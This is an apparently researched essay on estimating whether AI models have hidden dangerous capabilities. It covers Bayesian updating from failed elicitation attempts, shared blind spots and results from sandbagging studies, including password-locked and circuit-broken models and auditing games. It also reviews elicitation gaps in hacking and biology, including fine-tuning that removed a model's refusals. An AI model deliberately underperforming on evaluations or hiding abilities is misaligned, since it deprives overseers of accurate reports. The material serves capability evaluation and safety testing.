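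A tester cannot use the algorithm to get a probability, however. It is far too slow to run on anything like the weights of a large model, and its guarantees hold in the long run, so they set no useful limit on how wrong its current probability for a particular statement may be. A tester can still adopt its standard that no simple rule should be able to profit steadily by betting against one's probabilities. If someone could have made money for years by betting that abilities the tester called 10% likely would turn up, the tester's probabilities were too low, even though the weights already determined every answer.

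### How people judge settled facts

An ideal reasoner with the same information would give each face of a die the same probability whether the die is about to roll or has already landed out of sight. In 1970 the psychologists Rothbart and Snyder asked people to bet on a die either before rolling it or after rolling it but before seeing the result. Those who guessed beforehand were more confident and bet significantly more money, according to Heath and Tversky. Heath and Tversky also asked 184 people to choose between betting on whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow and betting on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, and 67 per cent preferred tomorrow. They explain this by saying that people feel more ignorant when they don't know something that somebody could know.

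Later experiments cast doubt on the preference for guessing before a throw rather than after it. Robinson, Pendle and colleagues (2009), in *Guessing imagined and live chance events*, found this preference among 71 undergraduates and 28 older adults who only imagined throwing a die, but it reversed with a real die. *Guessing Chance Events*, a conference poster on the same research by Rowley, McColgan and colleagues, reports that teenagers in groups of 46 and 93 preferred to guess after the throw, as did 17 adults.

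Control over the outcome also seems to affect when people prefer to guess. Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011), in *Agency Affects Adults’, But Not Children’s, Guessing Preferences*, had people guess the colour of a circle drawn out of sight with one of five identical-looking pens. When participants picked the pen themselves, 79 of 124 preferred to guess before picking it. When the experimenter picked the pen and drew the circle, another 65 participants showed no significant preference for guessing before or after. Harris and colleagues suggest that people fear being blamed for a wrong guess about something they caused.

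Calibration depends on the probabilities people state, not on when they prefer to guess. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) measured those probabilities directly in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* and found that people give numbers closer to 0% or 100% when they see a question as knowable than when they see it as a matter of chance. In one study, 150 basketball fans estimated the chances in 28 tournament games and rated how knowable the results were on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on the scale, their estimates were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%.

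In another study, about 200 people answered questions on twelve subjects. They claimed complete certainty in 43% of their answers about the relative size of two oceans, but in only 2% of their answers about a football match between Italy and Germany. Some of this gap is reasonable, because people know more about oceans than about the result of a match. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which 100 students all answered the same questions, about which of two cities would be hotter on a future date. Beforehand, half of the students looked for a pattern in a series of letters and the other half treated the series as random. The students who looked for a pattern gave estimates that were 2.9 points more extreme. This is the weakest of the results, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how knowable they rated the weather.

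Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people who saw events as knowable gave more extreme estimates, with about the same accuracy overall. Their estimates were worse calibrated but better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Being more extreme made the estimates more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones.

If AI testers are like these participants, thinking of an ability as a fact already fixed in the weights may push their estimates towards 2% or 98%. Reminding them that the claim is one of many similar ones might make their estimates less extreme. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans about a single Chicago–Detroit game. Those who saw only that game's date gave Chicago a 72% chance on average, while those who also saw the dates of two other games between the same teams gave it 63%. But the correction can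 go too far. Fox and Ülkümen cite several studies in which people were overconfident about their individual answers but then underestimated how many they had got right.

### How firm a probability is

Before the raid, Obama's advisers gave him widely different probabilities that bin Laden was in the compound. In the accounts Friedman and Zeckhauser collect, the leader of the CIA team said 95% and the CIA official Michael Morell said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser say he settled on about 50/50, although *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that reading of his remarks.

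Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number for someone who must act at once. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, that number is their average, 69%. More trustworthy estimates should get more weight, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the 40%, which came from analysts told to argue against the prevailing view.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts start by thinking that a war is 5% likely. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should probably go above 40% rather than take the average of 35%. The same applies to two testers who have each seen a different worrying result from the same model.

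A single number cannot show how much the estimate might change. People often call this "confidence", but Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that analysts and decision makers struggle to define that term. In the bin Laden article, they propose stating how far new information could move the probability within a given period, which they call its responsiveness. They imagine analysts who put the probability that bin Laden is there at 70%. In one version, the analysts have run out of sources, and in a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the other, they have a 35% chance of finding proof within the month that he is there, a 15% chance of finding proof that he is not, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The expected probability after a month is 70% in both versions, but waiting is worth much more in the second.

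A developer's present probability must always equal the average probability it expects to hold later. If it puts the probability of a dangerous ability at 10% but expects its next round of tests to raise that to 20% on average, its estimate should already be 20%. The estimate can still change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must balance.

Suppose two developers each put the probability of the one-year claim at 40% for their own model. One has spent months on fine-tuning and expects its estimate to stay between 37% and 43% after another week of work. The other has tried only prompting. It plans to spend a week on fine-tuning, which it thinks has a 25% chance of demonstrating the ability, and would lower its estimate to 20% if that failed. This is consistent with its current estimate, because 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20% = 40%. If both had to decide on safeguards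 today and faced the same consequences, they should make the same decision. But if each could postpone its release for a week with little harm, the second developer would have a much better reason to wait.

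## How much should failed attempts lower the probability?

How much a failed attempt should lower the probability depends on its detection chance, which is the probability that the attempt would reveal the ability if the model had it. The planned week of fine-tuning had a detection chance of 62.5%, so the developer expected a failure to lower its probability from 40% to 20%. The week of prompting had a detection chance of 10%, so its failure lowered the probability of the one-year claim only from 40% to 37.5%.

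Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns a detection chance into an update. Let p be the tester's credence beforehand, d the detection chance of each attempt and k the number of attempts, all of which fail. If the model has the ability, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − d)^k. If it lacks the ability, they are certain to fail, provided the grading is sound. The new credence is the part of the total probability of k failures that comes from the case in which the model has the ability:

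P(ability, given k failures) = p(1 − d)^k / (p(1 − d)^k + 1 − p)

Suppose a tester starts at 50% and tries three elicitation methods, each with a 60% chance of detecting the capability if the model has it. If the model has the capability, all three fail with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. After three failures, the probability that the model has the capability falls to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.5), or about 6%.

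The same rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it lacks it. Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − d. With a detection chance d of 60%, three failures multiply the odds by 0.064, whatever probability the tester started with. A tester who began at 90% ends at 37%, and one who began at 10% ends at 0.7%. Two testers who agree about every test can therefore still disagree widely afterwards. With a detection chance of only 10%, it takes 26 failures to lower the odds as much as three failures at 60%.

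### When attempts fail for the same reason

Multiplying the chances is right only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons, and often they don't. Three prompting methods may all fail because the model needs a tool that none of them supplied, or because the grading program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. When Anthropic's testers left out chain-of-thought prompting, repeating the same test could not have made up for it. A model that deliberately underperformed in tests could also defeat every method that relied on its cooperation.

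Suppose the tester thinks that, if the model has the ability, there is a 20% chance that all three methods share a flaw that prevents them from revealing it. Otherwise, the tests are independent and each has a 60% chance of detecting the ability. The probability that a model with the ability fails all three is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 0.25. If the tester started at 50%, three failures lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 20%, instead of the 6% they would give if the tests were fully independent.

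| Failed attempts | Credence, if attempts are independent | Credence, with a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 34% |
| 2 | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 16.7% |

More failures of this kind cannot lower the credence below 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, because they give no evidence against the blind spot. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having whenever the credence exceeded 2%. A tester who starts at 50% could get below 2% with five independent failures. If there may be a blind spot, no number of these failures is enough unless the blind spot's probability is below about 2%, and few testers could defend a figure that low.

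Trying a different method is more useful than repeating the old ones. If a new method has a 50% chance of revealing the ability even when the others cannot, its failure would lower the probability from 17% to about 9%. A thousand more failures of the old methods could not lower it that far.

Uncertainty about the detection chance has a similar but milder effect. If each method's detection chance is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, and the methods are good or bad together, the average is still 60%. But three failures lower the tester's probability that the model has the capability only to 15%, because the failures are also evidence that the methods were poor.

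### Zero successes in n trials

A tester who doesn't want to choose a prior credence can calculate an upper limit on the success rate instead. If the true rate is r, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The 95% limit is the value of r at which this probability is 5%. For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of thumb behind Wang and colleagues' figure of 2.3% for 128 failures. Fifty failures give a limit of 6%, and 300 give 1%.

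The limit applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred failures with a clumsy prompt show that the success rate with that prompt is probably under 1%. They don't limit what the rate could be with a better prompt, a debugging tool or ten times as many tokens. The trials must also be independent. If a tester runs ten tasks thirty times each, and the model either can or cannot do each task, the 300 failures are closer to ten trials. The limit on the share of such tasks the model can do is then about 26%.

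Even under the tested conditions, a low limit on the success rate per attempt may not make success unlikely over many attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a 1% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

The limit and the Bayesian update can also make the same results look quite different. The tester in the earlier example gave credences of 60% to a success rate of about zero, 30% to a rate of 2% and 10% to a rate of 50%. After a hundred failures, the limit is 3%, which does not exclude the 2% rate. But the tester's credence in that rate falls from 30% to 6%, because a model with a 2% success rate has only about a 13% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. The 6% is more useful for a decision, but it depends on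 the tester's initial credences.

### Where the detection chance comes from

Researchers can measure how likely a method is to detect an ability by testing it on models in which they have hidden one themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on good demonstrations was very effective. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less of the performance, however many the researchers used.

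The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without demonstrating any. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked models were imitating a model so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The chance that reward training detects a hidden capability therefore depends on how often the model produces the right behaviour without being shown it.

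*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, in which one team prepared the models and another examined them. The red team prepared five models. Two hid an ability, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the models that were hiding an ability, without training any of them, and classified one of the five correctly. Prompting misled the blue team most, because one of the models with a hidden ability gained less from the team's prompts than some honest models did, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score.

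The blue team then had another 80 hours in which it could fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the hidden performance of one model. The other model hid an ability that involved using software tools. The blue team ran out of time before trying the method on it, but the method worked when the researchers tried it after the game. A realistic estimate of the chance of detection therefore has to include the chance that testers try the right method in time. Training against refusals recovered nothing from either model, and training on a different task failed when the model hid its ability on only one task.

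Two successes with two models are also weak evidence that the method is reliable. A method that works on only 22% of hidden abilities would succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty. Fine-tuning weakens the assumption that only a model with the ability can pass. At noughts and crosses, most of the models scored nearly perfectly after a single demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. On the tool-using task, training raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13.

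*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the kinds of test model that Hofstätter and colleagues had used in *The Elicitation Game*. Some were ordinary password-locked models. Others had also gone through circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing and is meant to make the ability harder to recover. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly without the password. Guessing would score about 25%.

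| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
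| Tuning selected internal components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

The last row shows the method Niyigaba and colleagues propose, which tunes only the components whose activity loses the most links with that of related components when the ability is hidden. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, where a few words of prompting worked well. The poor fine-tuning result fits the 2024 finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds of demonstrations, since Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main comparison.

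If a score of 50% or more counts as recovering the ability, all six methods failed on one of the four models. If the methods failed independently, each at the rate it showed across the four models, they would all fail together less than 2% of the time. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the circuit-broken chat model may have lost some of its ability in the training that hid it. Still, we would expect this pattern if the methods shared a blind spot.

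A detection chance measured on one model may also be badly wrong for another, because the same method can have very different effects on different models. In another of their experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly and then added five solved examples to the prompt. On a set of school science questions, one model's score rose from 18% to 87%, while another's fell from 17% to 6%.

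Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found an even sharper divide between hiding methods. They hid an ability in four ways and tried to recover it by resetting one feature of the model's internal activity at a single layer, or stage, of its computation. This worked in 28 of 33 cases across three of the hiding methods, and in none of 15 cases for the fourth, circuit breaking. Pooling the results gives a detection chance of 58%, close to the 60% in the worked example. But a tester who failed to recover the ability from a circuit-broken model with five variants of this technique, and counted them as five independent attempts at 58%, would lower the probability of the ability from 50% to about 1% even though the model has it.

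Tan and colleagues then used a different method to recover the ability completely from the circuit-broken models. They inserted the internal activity that a password produces into the model's computation. Even a wrong password worked, as long as it had the right format. Both of their methods copy from a condition in which the model already performs well, and a tester who doesn't know whether the ability exists has no such condition to copy from.

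### Abilities that nobody hid on purpose

Some experimental evidence supports Redwood Research's worry that deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, small models that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that had it added after training. An ability that went unnoticed throughout a model's original training may be more like the abilities locked from the start.

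*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* also gives three reasons for caution. A password lock may rest on a simple internal rule, while a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in complicated ways. A locked model has learned to imitate an attempt at the task, which gives reward training a starting point that might be missing in a natural case. Finally, researchers usually train the model to be good at the task before they hide the ability, so the ability may be easier to bring out than one that nobody trained for.

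On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to defeat the testers, but most missed abilities aren't deliberately hidden. A tester who forgets to let a model write out its reasoning can fix the mistake in an afternoon. However, experiments with password-locked models show only whether a method can reveal an ability that some prompt could have revealed. They can't be used to estimate the chance of detecting abilities that need better tools or a larger token budget, and McFadyen and colleagues found large gains from such changes.

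The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing methods than for setting d. They give good reason to include fine-tuning, use strong demonstrations and combine methods that work differently. A tester who applies their success rates to a natural case is guessing, and should check how much the answer changes when d is half as large. For the prior, p, the capabilities that later methods have drawn out of released models are a better guide than results from models locked for an experiment.

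### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only passes and failures discards some of the evidence, because one failure may have come much closer to success than another. A tester can use a model's probabilities for each next token to calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer to a particular request, even if it refuses every time the tester asks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the request's elicitation probability and use it to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than the tester can try.

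Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Statistical theory about the largest values in a sample suggests that, for large n, −ln Q(n) often follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Increasing n from 100 to 1,000 then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the law holds, the exponent shrinks to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. Among 100,000 requests, the tester should therefore expect the worst request to succeed about one time in 60, even if the model refused every request in the test.

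Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings, the average error was a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so some must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the requests instead of only the highest ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

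These forecasts mostly concerned one exact wording of an answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each request and counted those containing a key term. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal or brings a new scaffold breaks that assumption. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was a factor of a thousand, but many deployed models receive billions of requests. The method works best for short answers that the tester can write down beforehand. Nobody can list the thousands of commands in a successful network intrusion and compute their probability.

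### Tasks of graded difficulty

For long tasks, testers can learn more from a model's results on easier versions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, assigns each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and falls towards zero as the question gets harder.

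Suppose that results on easier tasks put a model's ability at 2. The model should then solve 73% of tasks at difficulty 1, 27% at difficulty 3 and 1.8% at difficulty 6 under this formula. If attempts are independent, a tester who makes 20 attempts at a task of difficulty 6 has a 70% chance of seeing no successes, so 20 failures would be only weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. A tester who makes 100 attempts has an 84% chance of seeing at least one success. METR's time-horizon estimates apply a similar idea, using the time a human expert needs as the measure of difficulty.

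The extrapolation fails if the hard task requires something that the easy ones don't. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, address this by modelling several abilities at once. They also object that item response theory scores are relative to a population, so a model's score can change when other models join the comparison. Their alternative, the measurement layout, describes how each task's demands combine with a single system's abilities to produce success or failure. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate those abilities from the system's results.

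Burden and colleagues' first example was a competition in which 68 AI agents looked for rewards in a simulated arena. An agent had to see the reward and reach it, so their layout multiplies the chance of seeing it by the chance of reaching it. If an agent finds large rewards far away but misses small ones nearby, its failures are evidence of poor vision and only weak evidence about its navigation. The researchers held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, the layout's predictions scored better than predictions based on each agent's overall success rate.

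For a stricter test, one group of the researchers invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another group tried to infer those strengths and weaknesses from simulated results. The agents differed in object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The second group described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was good at finding the one weakness of an otherwise capable agent, which testers need to do to decide whether a failure reflects the ability in question or something incidental. But it could not recognise agents that imitated object permanence with a trick, such as going to where the reward was last visible.

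The layout also led to wrong conclusions when it omitted a relevant factor. One invented agent understood that hidden objects still exist, but only in tasks with cups. Because the layout did not include the type of task, the researchers inferred that the agent lacked this ability altogether. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 for all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 whose traits the layout covered. None of these agents was a language model, and building a layout for network intrusion would require a detailed account of what each task demands.

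Graded tests also affect how likely a whole test programme is to miss a dangerous model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that any test demonstrates as the estimate. Since tests can miss abilities, this is a lower bound. Each level u has a test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests detect abilities around that level. If the model's true level is y, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than x is:

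F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

Suppose that a model's true level is 8 and the capability threshold is 5. If the tests have a sensitivity of 1 per unit at every level, they miss the crossing with probability e^(−3), or 5%. If the testers have built no tests for levels above 6, the tests cover only the unit between 5 and 6, and the chance of a miss rises to e^(−1), or 37%. Suppose a developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be at level 8 or below the threshold. If the tests then find no crossing, the developer should put the probability of level 8 at about 5% with the full set of tests, but 27% without the hardest ones.

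This calculation assumes that the tests detect different levels independently, so a shared blind spot would make both figures too low. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivities will usually be hard to estimate accurately. Their model is most useful for finding gaps in testing. If a developer has no test above a certain level, its only evidence is failures at the lower levels.

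## How much more have later methods got out of the same model?

One source for a prior credence is the history of models that people tested and later retested with better methods. The difference between the two scores is the elicitation gap only if the weights stayed the same.

### Comparisons that do not count

Many well-known before-and-after figures fail that condition. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some published scores come from an early version that was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others from the much stronger version that the companies received. These versions are different checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights at different points in training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also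 tested two checkpoints, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The extra training could explain all of that improvement, so we can't infer from it what the early weights could have done.

Effort can also change at the same time as the model. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 262% more in May 2026 than in the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money.

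Two other reported gains probably aren't elicitation gaps. METR (2024) found that success on a set of agent tasks rose from 5% with the raw version of GPT-4 to 30% with the June 2023 release, but OpenAI had trained the model further in between. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a rise from 33% with weak elicitation to 62.2% with strong elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic released two models under that name in 2024, so the scores may not come from the same one.

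### From one added sentence to better tools

The best-known early gain came from putting the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. With eight worked examples, it reached 93% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

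The sentence didn't help everywhere. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another set, StrategyQA, it appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the model scored 54.3% with no reasoning when the prompt ended in "The answer is". The low first score came from the answer format. Kojima and colleagues tried both formats on eleven sets of questions. The median gain from step-by-step prompting was 18 percentage points with one format and 9.5 with the other, so a badly designed first test can make a later method look almost twice as effective as it is.

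In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, argued that the tests were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with only an input that would break it. Their system, Project Naptime, let models reason in writing, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt.

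On tests of buffer overflows, in which input spills past the memory reserved for it, GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt and from 0.20 to a perfect 1.00 with twenty. With the same tools and twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models had trouble using the tools in sequence, and also scored lower because the prompt never mentioned a vulnerability. Adding a sentence that mentioned one raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to 0.72.

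Only part of Glazunov and Brand's headline gain on the harder memory-corruption tests, from 0.24 to 0.76, came from the new tools. The 0.24 was a different model's score, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Many of the problems also had an easy, unintended solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in twenty attempts with Naptime, and 0.32 in twenty attempts with the old prompt and an equally sensitive crash detector. The new tools therefore added 0.23 on these tests, and the rest of the headline gain came from extra attempts, the crash detector, the unintended solution and the different baseline model.

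The headline result of *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) also mixes models. The paper compares its 95% on InterCode-CTF, a collection of high-school-level hacking puzzles, with an earlier 29%. Google's Gemini 1.0 scored the 29%, while the 95% system used OpenAI's o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o to act. The paper also contains a fair comparison, which uses GPT-4o alone. With a basic agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 when allowed ten attempts. With a better agent and five attempts, it solved 79.

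The improvements were ordinary and took weeks. The researchers let the model see its full history, installed the tools it kept trying to use, and had it plan and reason before acting. They also worried that GPT-4o had seen some of the puzzles in training, because their agents sometimes guessed answers that belonged to other puzzles. When they asked an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles were probably just easy. Removing all nine from the later score would still leave 70.

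METR's study of GPT-4 is the main early case in which serious effort to improve a model's performance added little. On 195 tasks, including programming, web research and fixing servers, the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time with a simple agent that could run commands and Python. METR then added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the margin of error was about six points on each figure, and the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular ready-made agent programs did worse than METR's simple one, which shows that a tester can easily lower a model's score by accident.

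METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It kept some groups of tasks only if a similar agent had already solved a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried.

### Larger computing budgets

More recently, some of the largest gains have come from letting a model work for longer. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose between the top of the usual published token range and their own, larger limit. The average gain was 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics, with only twelve problems used). It was 1.3 points on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations). On Humanity's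 Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it didn't.

These figures depend heavily on the starting budget. Published TerminalBench tests already allow up to about 7.3 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues stopped at ten million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from one million and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests by ten million. A developer that tests at one million tokens should expect a much larger gap than one that tests at seven million.

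Hacking tasks respond more strongly to a larger token budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from ten million to fifty million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds three points, going from 2.5 million to fifty million tokens adds about 13. The average attempt at the fifty-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, so even the lone tester with $5,000 in the earlier example could afford hundreds of attempts.

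AISI also expresses the gain as a time horizon, here the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. Tasks that take a person longer also require more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With less than 30 million tokens, no model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Even a hundred failed attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore not show whether a model could finish it with more.

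AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger computing budget than older ones, which tend to get stuck and stay stuck. It therefore now runs models at several budgets and reports how reliable they are and which tasks they can solve at each. It is also trying to define the smallest budget at which the range of solvable tasks stops growing. AISI warns that the pattern may not hold in other fields, and METR's results suggest that it doesn't hold for some software tasks. Extra computing seems to help least where a model can't check its own work.

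Generating more answers helps only if there is a way to find the good ones. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published two months earlier, on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem. With 50 candidate programs for each part of a problem, the system scored 332 out of 600; with 5,000 it scored 447, enough for a gold medal. To choose what to submit, it ran the candidates on test inputs, grouped those that behaved identically, and had the model compare representatives of the groups in pairs. Programs picked at random from the same 5,000 scored only 300.

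A stronger model can also do part of a weaker model's reasoning. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which a capable model studied a type of task and wrote a scaffold for a weaker one. The gains were large and reliable on questions about what other people believe or intend. The paper compares the stronger model to a compiler, because it does the structural reasoning once and leaves the rest to the weaker model. Anyone claiming that a model has or lacks a capability should therefore state whether the elicitation budget allows such help.

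### OpenAI's search for the worst case

OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to elicit dangerous abilities from gpt-oss-120b before it released the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned a nearly finished checkpoint with OpenAI's best reward-training methods. First they trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, which worked almost completely. Then they trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles.

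Biology scores improved substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On questions about creating biological threats, the released version scores about zero because it won't answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' mark of about 20%. Harding and Sharadin recommend that testers set aside refusals of this kind. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, the model stayed below the experts even after the researchers built a training set for that skill. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the others.

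Hacking scores barely changed. The difference on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. Removing refusals could not help because the model had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from bad time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too soon, which the model's original training was already meant to correct. Training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per puzzle would raise the share solved to 75%.

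OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even with this fine-tuning the model did not reach High in biology or hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent ones. OpenAI said it had set some of the scores that would count as High internally for biology. But it did not publish the scores for either area, so outsiders can't tell how large an elicitation gap would have changed the verdict. METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review, and METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request.

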